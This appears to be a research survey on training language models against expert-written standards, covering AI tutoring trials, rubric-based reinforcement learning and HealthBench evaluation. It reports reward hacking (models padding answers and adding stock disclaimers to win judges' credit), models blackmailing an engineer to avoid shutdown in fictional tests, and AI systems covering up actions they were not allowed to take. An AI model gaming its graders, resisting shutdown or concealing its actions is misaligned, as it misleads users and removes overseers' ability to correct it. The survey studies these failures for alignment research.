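*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of LearnLM with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Seventeen human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it, and sent 76.4% of them with no more than two characters changed. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66.2% of first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.4 to +12.4 points, so LearnLM was probably better but may have been no better.

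The tutors' edits corrected problems that the instructions had not covered. The researchers had told LearnLM to ask questions that helped pupils find their own mistakes, but 44.3% of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking after the pupil had understood or lost patience. A good tutor knows when to stop, but that is hard to write into an instruction before seeing how pupils react.

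Google has since built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini, where they support the Guided Learning feature. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, classes that used Guided Learning in about half their mathematics lessons gained 0.258 standard deviations over classes with ordinary lessons (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, so it behaved as its designers intended. But the pupils also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed specially structured lessons, and no class used a model without the teaching material. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, notes that pupils already good at mathematics benefited most and that more trials are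 under way.

In November 2026, Google began bringing Guided Learning to every Google Classroom in the world, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). Meltzer (2026) reports in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* that it will be the default chatbot there. Teachers can still give it their own instructions, but it has to teach in some particular way when they don't, so Google has had to choose an ideal of teaching for those classes.

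### Which gains come from the values?

A model can improve simply because someone has trained it further, as the control models in PALMS did. The closest comparison in each study shows how much of its gain could have come from something other than the standard:

| Study | Closest comparison | Difference | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Same training, Anthropic's principles | Less bias on all nine dimensions | Content of the constitutions, chance |
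| Gunjal and colleagues | Same training, judge without a rubric | +10.9 points | Content of the physicians' rubrics |
| Bansal and colleagues | Same training, automatic score only | About +2 points | The experts' criteria |
| Sana and colleagues | Same method, all raters | Wins 61.8% | Mix of raters, less data, more repetition |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses | Anything that changed between the models |
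| Modi and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Preference strength of 13% | Teaching material, extra training |

The first three studies give good evidence that the content of a standard affects what a model learns, but much weaker evidence that asking practitioners helps. Only Gunjal and colleagues compared a practitioners' standard with one from another source, and the physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a language model had written from reference answers. The physicians' rubrics mostly tested medical knowledge, which a language model can get from textbooks. Nobody has made the same comparison for a standard like the encyclopedia editors', whose rules differ from what a model would have written by itself.

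## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a standard?

A model trained on rubric scores learns to do whatever raises them, which may not be what the people who wrote the rubric wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

With a rubric, this can happen in two ways. The judge may give an answer credit for a criterion it doesn't meet. For example, an answer about the Kalmar Union might use the term "personal union" without explaining it, and the judge might accept this as a definition. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. If the encyclopedia's rubric has no criterion about invented facts, an answer can include a made-up treaty and still get full marks. A better judge would notice the missing definition, but it would still have no reason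 to deduct marks for the treaty.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their reference was a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

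The panel took no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the judge and the panel graded the model's answers to the same 300 test questions. The researchers then looked only at criteria that the judge had just started to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

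| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score levelled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

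The 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's score was false. Once a model has made the easy improvements, mistakes make up a larger share of new credits, so the rate could rise even if the judge made no more mistakes than before. The gap between the judge's score and the panel's is clearer evidence. On HealthBench, the medically trained model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% under the weak judge, then slipped to 27.7%. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.6%. The model trained under the weak judge therefore still improved, but hacking reduced its gain.

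Some of the credits that the panel rejected may be disagreements between equally good judges rather than errors by the strong judge. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did.

### How judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. The examples here are invented:

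| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | Names the three kingdoms and the first monarch | Names only the kingdoms |
| Reading in what the answer leaves unsaid | 35% | Explains why the union ended | States that it ended in 1523 |
| Accepting something merely close | 29% | Defines "personal union" | Describes a military alliance |

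The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can prevent many mistakes of the first kind by splitting each compound criterion in two. The other two kinds depend more on the judge.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a real case in which a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit for meeting the criterion.

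To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the two models gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left a trace of the required content, but probably not often enough to explain rates as high as 82% and 70%.

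One grading error by the judge can change what a model learns, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. In the earlier example with four answers about the Kalmar Union, the answer that left "personal union" undefined had an advantage of 0. If the judge wrongly credits it with defining the term, its score rises from 0.75 to 1.00 and its advantage becomes +0.99. Training then encourages it as much as the answer that defines the term.

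Judges can also have biases unrelated to the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such biases. Training a small model on health conversations raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 with an ordinary judge, but lowered it to 36.1 with a judge that gave extra credit for self-praise. Models began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to occur in good answers anyway, which also makes such a bias hard to spot.

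### A higher score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for gaps in the rubrics themselves. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with the original model's. When the three panel models had the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Without the rubrics, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

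| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things. Criteria for stating a fact, listing three symptoms, adding a disclaimer and the like carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "mention" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

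It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or bore the reader, so each added sentence might earn a point and rarely loses one. As answers met more of the "mention" criteria, they contained more false claims, though the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The rating scale counted errors, so the accuracy rating may have dropped mainly because the answers made more claims. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

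The reversal in preferences is probably somewhat exaggerated. The judges without the rubrics were still told to count false claims and to put a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. Padded answers also lost marks for both conciseness and relevance. In effect, the researchers compared two standards, and the second favoured short answers. No person compared the answers. Still, most readers with a medical question would probably mind an answer that was nearly three times as long and contained more errors.

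### When a stock sentence is enough

A clinician may believe that a chatbot should get people to a doctor in time. Doing this takes judgement, because someone with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance and someone with a mild rash may need nothing. A rubric can easily reduce this value to a criterion like one in the medical collection, that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A model can meet this criterion by ending every answer with the same sentence.

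The model seems to have learned to add safety disclaimers without giving safer answers. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any criterion type, while its safety rating fell slightly. Once every answer in a group contains a disclaimer, training doesn't reward the model for making the advice more urgent for one patient than for another.

The sentence could even harm some people. The former prisoners in the Second Life Project had reason to fear that a therapist would report them to a parole officer.

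A clinician could write criteria that a stock sentence cannot meet. For the patient with chest pain, a criterion might require the answer to begin by telling the user to call an ambulance. For the rash, it might require any answer that sends the user to a doctor to say which changes would make a visit necessary.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The idea is that a trick for meeting one criterion no longer raises the score every time, whereas a generally good answer scores well whichever criteria remain.

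The models were trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked their answers. With full rubrics, the stronger judge's science score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5%, then averaged 50.4% late in training. With half the criteria dropped at each step, the score peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4% late in training. In medicine, dropping half the criteria raised the late average from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none.

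Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A developer who stopped the ordinary science training at its peak would have a much better model than one who used dropout and kept going. With dropout, the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge did not on 37% of medical criteria, compared with 40% without it.

Near-duplicate criteria also make dropout less effective. If three criteria reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out independently, all three are left out together only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria as a block. But dropout can't add a criterion missing from the original set, and on average it leaves each criterion's relative influence unchanged.

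Stopping at the right moment usually requires a stronger judge to spot the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, let it write answers, and measured how probable those answers would be with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log *p*(token | question) − log *p*(token | question and rubric)]

As the gap approaches zero, the model without the rubric writes more like the model with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal works because a model follows a rubric in its prompt fairly well. By the panel's grading, the original medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt, while the version trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without it. The comparison favours the prompted model because many criteria reveal facts that the answer should contain. The signal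 can't show what the rubric leaves out, because its target is answers that follow the rubric.

### Discarding criteria that the judge applies inconsistently

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge apply every criterion to every answer five times. If the verdicts on a single answer keep changing, apparent differences between answers may be noise. The paper uses the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how reliable the average of the five verdicts is, and keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% chance that this reliability is 0.5 or more. A reliability of at least 0.5 requires a correlation of at least 1/6 between repeated verdicts on the same answer.

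By the researchers' measure, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training on HealthBench. Discarding unreliable ones raised a small model's score from 46.2% to 49.7%, while discarding the same proportion at random lowered it to 43.1%. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the new model's answers on 72 of 100 health questions and the ordinary model's on 9, with 19 ties. For law and finance, the split was 79 to 18. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because people judged the answers as a whole.

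The paper also reports that the judge's agreement with experts in law and finance rose from 72% to 96%. Discarding criteria can't explain the whole increase, because the method discarded about 15% of the verdicts, and 28% of all verdicts had been mistaken.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. If the judge always accepts "guidelines differ between regions" as asking where a patient lives, the criterion can pass the consistency test. When the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, the judge became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by over 15%. Discarding criteria can't fill a gap in the rubric and may open one. A rule against talking down to readers is probably harder to apply consistently than a rule about dates, so the editors could lose the criterion they care about most. Yin and colleagues reduce this risk by protecting any criterion with a weight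 of 8 or more. They also penalise long answers, which helps limit padding even if the rubric doesn't cover it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before the model being trained can exploit them. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

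The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired ones. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible flaws without writing bad answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so most of the benefit came from better criteria. Small models trained on the repaired rubrics beat those trained on other model-written rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style.

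Of the four remedies, this one deals most directly with missing criteria. It also requires each criterion to check only one thing, which should prevent some of the judge's mistakes with compound criteria. But a model determines what counts as a flaw, so it is likely to miss flaws that only an experienced practitioner would notice. The judge can still misread the repaired criteria during training.

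Practitioners could write the attacks themselves. The encyclopedia's editors discovered several of their rules by reacting to deliberately unsuitable answers. They could next try to write an answer that follows all twelve rules but that they would still refuse to publish.

### Revising the rubric during training

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge scores each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and the answer gets the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, the method also gives more weight to types of criteria the model often fails and rewords ambiguous criteria. It accepts a new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a stronger panel and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged.

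On the accuracy criteria of the hardest HealthBench questions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 13.0% when trained with revised rubrics, compared with 10.6% for ordinary training on a fixed rubric. But a modified version of GRPO reached 13.3% without changing the rubric. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training with revised rubrics scored slightly higher than the modified GRPO (10.3% to 9.7%). Each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear whether revising the rubric helps more than a better training method would.

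The revisions changed 45% of the physicians' criteria at least once, either in their wording or in a label for how they apply when a fact in the case changes. Yet when Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubrics, it scored only 9.0%. The revisions seem to have addressed the mistakes the first model was making at the time, without producing a better standard overall. This is a problem for a community that wants to approve one document and hold a developer to it. Shan and Shao (2026) also warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that criteria can drift when a rubric and a model change together.

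Each revision has to keep the original meaning, so the method cannot add a requirement that the physicians forgot. It partly compensates by reducing the reward for any answer that is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. The same judge also gives all three scores for each criterion, so it may make the same mistake in all of them.

### Do practitioners write safer rubrics?

Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* both trained on rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, and *Rubric Armor* also repairs model-written rubrics. These studies don't show that practitioners can avoid reward hacking by writing their own rubrics.

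Having practitioners write the criteria is unlikely to stop a judge from misjudging them. Fan and Yoon started from the physicians' own HealthBench rubrics, and the training reward still rose while a stronger panel's scores fell. The unstable verdicts that Yin and colleagues found were also on physicians' criteria. The judge has to apply a criterion such as "asks about the patient's circumstances" from its wording alone, without the practitioner's knowledge of exactly what it means.

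Rubrics written by practitioners may cover what matters better than model-written ones. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics is on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, over twice the share in the model-written medical rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Judges without the rubrics preferred the original model in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner. But the model had trained on the model-written rubrics, so these results don't show what training on the physicians' rubrics would do. Gunjal and colleagues did train on the physicians' rubrics, but they graded the result with rubrics of the same kind, which would have any gaps the training rubrics had.

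Practitioners can also forget to write down what they all take for granted, as the encyclopedia's editors at first did with storytelling. A physician may not think to write "do not bury the warning under ten paragraphs", because no colleague would bury it. A model in training produces thousands of answers that no colleague would write, so practitioners need to read some of them while they can still change the rubric.

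## Does the trained behaviour carry over to situations the standard did not cover?

The encyclopedia's editors wrote their twelve rules for answers to readers' questions. Suppose the encyclopedia later lets pupils submit school essays for comments. No rule covers how to tell a fifteen-year-old that half the dates in an essay are wrong. The editors would still have a good idea of what to write, because they know what they dislike about condescension. They would want a model trained on "Do not talk down to the reader" to work out what to write too.

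Practitioners can't list every case, so a value is more useful than a rule only if the model extends it to new cases roughly as they would. If the model learns only the cases it has seen, they might as well give it a longer list of rules, which are easier to check.

### What models infer from choices

If an editor keeps picking answers that are both respectful and formal, those choices alone don't show which quality the editor cares about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle this problem by showing them choices in which a value and a surface feature always go together, then asking them to predict a choice that separates the two.

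In one item, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The value is avoiding harm to the people involved, and the surface feature is whether the tool adapts to its user:

| Stage | One tool | The other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm and adapts (the user always picks this) | Corrects past errors and never adapts |
| Test | Avoids harm but never adapts | Corrects past errors and adapts |

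A model has followed the value if it predicts the harm-avoiding tool in the test, and the surface feature if it predicts the adaptive tool.

The nine models followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 tests, below the 50% expected from guessing. Rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, and giving the models 40 examples helped no more than giving them five. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the overall rate to 25%, apparently because the surface features kept coming up in their reasoning.

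The examples fit both explanations, and the user might have wanted an adaptive tool, so the other 70% are not exactly mistakes. People might do no better at inferring the user's value from the examples. When the researchers checked their items with human participants, they told the participants which value the user held, so those checks did not test this.

Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%. When the researchers named the values, the models were good at matching them to the options. This suggests that the models had more trouble inferring a value than applying one, which is a reason to ask practitioners what they value and not just which answers they prefer. But the items with named values also had no misleading examples, which made them easier.

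The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better. The examples appeared only in the prompt, and the models were not trained on the choices. The results show which of the two explanations the models tend to favour when both fit, but training on thousands of real choices could produce a different tendency.

A developer can avoid some of the problem by choosing examples carefully. If every answer the editors approve is formal, the developer can ask them to judge some answers that are respectful but informal and some that are formal but condescending.

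### Training one value can change others

Even if a model learns the intended value, the training may also change its other behaviour. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) looked for such side effects with 15 values. Most were desirable or neutral, such as empathy, honesty, fairness, privacy, creativity and humour, but deception and violence were included for comparison.

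The researchers used a language model to list the values expressed by each response in four existing collections of preferences. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it and made that response the preferred one, even if the original raters had rejected it. They then used DPO to train eight open models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, on each value separately.

The labels were much more accurate for some values than for others. Human annotators found honesty in 84% of the responses they checked from the honesty set, but empathy in only 38% of those from the empathy set. Arora and colleagues suspect that people expect a chatbot to be empathetic and notice empathy only when it is unusually strong.

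To see how the models had changed, the researchers gave them political writing tasks, harmful requests, and prompts that invite a chatbot to present itself as human. They found three kinds of side effect:

- **Related values:** models given creativity also expressed innovation, and those given justice also expressed fairness. Some of these pairs are close to synonyms, so part of the effect may come from how the labelling model chose its words.
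- **Refusals:** models refused more harmful requests when given empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and fewer when given deception or violence. Creativity reduced refusals more than either of those two.
- **Human-like language:** models became more empathetic and validating whichever value they were given. Those given humour sometimes claimed to have a body.

The comparison between the creativity and violence results isn't fair. The creativity set had 30,779 pairs, while the violence set had only 637. Also, in about half of the creativity pairs, training rewarded a response the original raters had rejected, and some raters may have rejected it because it was harmful.

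The increase in validation could matter to therapists, since Chi and colleagues found that lay raters often fail to notice when a model is siding with a user. But the increase appeared whichever value a model was trained on, so the likely cause is something the models had in common, such as the style of the preference data.

The system prompt is another possible cause of these side effects. The models that refused more and validated more generally had a prompt telling them to express the value, while the original models used for comparison did not. For models that had already been through post-training, the prompt had far more influence than the new training. The post-trained Mistral model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers at first, 4.5% after training, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. The side effects may therefore come mostly from telling a model to be creative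 or fair, so a developer who only puts a standard in the prompt should look for them too.

The researchers also cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues that did involve training. Models fine-tuned to be warmer agreed with users more and made more factual errors.

### Predicting which values will move

Predicting side effects before training would be useful. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on 49 values, one value at a time, and measured how each run affected 66 values. All the values came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They tested the models on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions.

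If a model acts on some value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

Suppose a model sides with privacy in 60% of scenarios. If training on honesty raises this to 70%, the effect is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. If the share instead falls to 45%, the effect is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25.

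The researchers then tried to predict these effects without using the trained models. The simplest method compared the written descriptions of two values, assuming that values with similar descriptions would change together. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects.

Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each response. To build a persona vector, the researchers collect responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, then subtract the average activations for the opposing responses from the average for the supporting ones. The resulting vector is a direction that represents the value inside the model. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45.

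That is much better than comparing descriptions, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank. Liu and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from their list of values, and descriptions would probably have predicted those pairs well. Still, people who approve a standard by reading it may not be able to tell from the wording which other behaviours will change. For example, the editors' rules on neutral tone and on avoiding moral judgements sound related, but a model could learn one without the other.

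Persona vectors also helped predict how well a model would keep to a whole set of values. The researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model went back to following them. Models recovered more often when the vectors for their six values were more similar (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict recovery.

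It would be premature for a profession to respond by dropping values that don't fit with the rest. Six similar values may hold up better only because training on them is like training on one value six times. And a clinician's standard has to include both kindness and frankness, even if a model represents them very differently.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Anthropic has tested more directly whether reasons help. In 2025, its researchers found that Claude and other models acting on their own in fictional scenarios sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave this way.

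The researchers began with training examples that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated thousands of scenarios with a tempting but unethical option, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses that did not take it. After training on these responses, the model still misbehaved in 15% of the tests, down from 22%.

The researchers then had Claude write new responses to the same kind of scenario, with extra instructions such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, Claude still refused the unethical option, but more often explained the ethical considerations behind its decision. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

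A third set of examples looked quite different from the tests. In these conversations, a user asks for advice about their own ethical dilemma, and the model replies thoughtfully and in line with Claude's constitution. A model trained on about 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of the reasoned, test-like examples. It also did better on an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour.

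| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good action | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good action with reasons | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same, without the final rewrite | 19% |

For the final rewrite in the last row, Claude reads the relevant part of the constitution and revises the advice to fit it better. Without this step, training on the advice was hardly more useful than no training. Much of the benefit therefore depended on how well the advice expressed the constitution.

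The comparison between the two test-like sets is good evidence for including reasons, because the model refuses the unethical option in both. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the extra instructions also described particular values, such as working within established rules, and may have improved the responses in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and values and on stories about AI systems behaving well, followed by some ordinary conversations. In the largest version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. Many showed a character calmly handling a difficult conversation and explained the character's thinking. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

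The researchers think the documents work because a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Similarly, if the encyclopedia chatbot's training covered only encyclopedia answers, it might respond to the school essay the way people usually give feedback online.

### Why Anthropic is still worried

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging assessment than that study had. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to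 take.

This is a judgement in a post about research priorities, not an experimental result. But the people who made it study Claude closely, and their company has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over further than other training, but most of it may still not carry over far enough. They also found that some training had narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name. This could be a problem for the encyclopedia, whose chatbot may well not be called Claude.

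Trained behaviour may also fail to carry over from one language to another. Liu and colleagues cite research by Kearney and others in which Claude expressed noticeably different values depending on the language of the prompt. A Nordic encyclopedia would therefore need to test its chatbot in the languages its readers use, even if the developer had trained and tested the model in English.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more hopeful results. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But these problems already had good tests, and a new test of flattery is much more like the original test than a school essay is like an encyclopedia article.

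OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improves behaviour on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. How far a value carries over may depend heavily on the model and the quality of the training data.

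### Recording practitioners' reasons

These results suggest that practitioners should record their reasons along with their rules. For the ban on direct address, the editors might write:

- **Rule:** Do not address the reader directly.
- **Reason:** "You" makes assumptions about who is reading.
- **Exception:** Instructions that someone may need to follow in an emergency.

Bell and colleagues used people's reasons to work out general principles. Here the reasons would also go into the training examples, so that the model practises explaining why one answer is better than another. The reason for this rule gives the model some guidance on the school essay. The chatbot already knows that the reader wrote the essay, so addressing them as "you" requires far fewer assumptions than it would in an encyclopedia article.

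The evidence for doing this is promising but indirect, because none of these studies used values gathered from a community of practice. *Teaching Claude Why* is the only one that compared training with and without fuller reasons, and Claude wrote those reasons itself, guided by Anthropic's values. The Deep Value Benchmark took its values from moral philosophy and psychology, Arora and colleagues took theirs from existing preference data, and Liu and colleagues used Claude's constitution.

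Training on professional standards may also carry over differently from training on general ethics. A model's training data contains many arguments against blackmail, so a short explanation of why it is wrong can build on them. The data probably contains very little about why one encyclopedia avoids the word "you". Including the editors' reasons could help more, because the model would be unlikely to infer them, or less, because it has little related knowledge to connect them to.

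A bigger risk is that the stated reason isn't the editor's real one. An editor who says that "you" makes assumptions about the reader may object because the word is too informal. A model trained on the stated reason might use "you" in comments on a pupil's essay, where the reader is known, but the editor would still object. Checking whether a reason predicts the editor's next edit would catch this only if some of the texts came from outside the encyclopedia's usual work.

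## How can behaviour be checked against the standard?

Suppose the encyclopedia trains a chatbot on its editors' twelve rules and wants to know whether the training worked. It could check whether the chatbot's answers obey the rules, whether the rules capture what the editors meant, or whether readers find the answers good. An answer about the Kalmar Union could obey every rule but be too stiff for any editor to publish, while a fifteen-year-old could stop following an answer that pleased the editors in its first paragraph.

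A judge can check whether a model obeys the written standard using the standard alone, so many tests, including C3AI's adherence tests, check only this. Answering the other two questions requires people to judge the model's responses without looking at the rules. CoVal's validation partly did this by comparing its criteria with people's own rankings.

### Physicians' criteria and an automatic judge

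OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on HealthBench, which it released in 2025. Some of its 5,000 conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give the examples of 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and −8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. As in CoVal's full version, a response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

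GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. To check its verdicts against physicians', OpenAI used a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's credits that physicians agree with, and recall is the share of the physicians' credits that the judge also gives. If physicians credit 10 responses and the judge credits 12, including 8 of the physicians' 10, precision is 8/12, recall is 8/10 and F1 is 0.73.

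HealthBench averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 when compared with the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 when compared with each other.

GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. Neither figure is high, since flipping a coin would score about 0.5. The check also doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 would judge answers from a model trained to get high scores from it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a weak judge made more and more mistakes in the new credits it gave as training went on.

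Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to test AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. They searched for 3,611 HealthBench questions in September 2026. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They averaged only 283 words, so the low completeness score may partly reflect a choice to be brief, which some readers would welcome. More worryingly, where physicians had anticipated a specific false or dangerous claim, 22.2% of overviews contained it.

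Accuracy was also unrelated to how well an overview's cited pages supported its statements. The two may be more closely linked for the encyclopedia's chatbot, which draws on edited articles instead of the open web. Still, the encyclopedia's editors shouldn't assume an answer is right just because it matches its source.

### What a high score means

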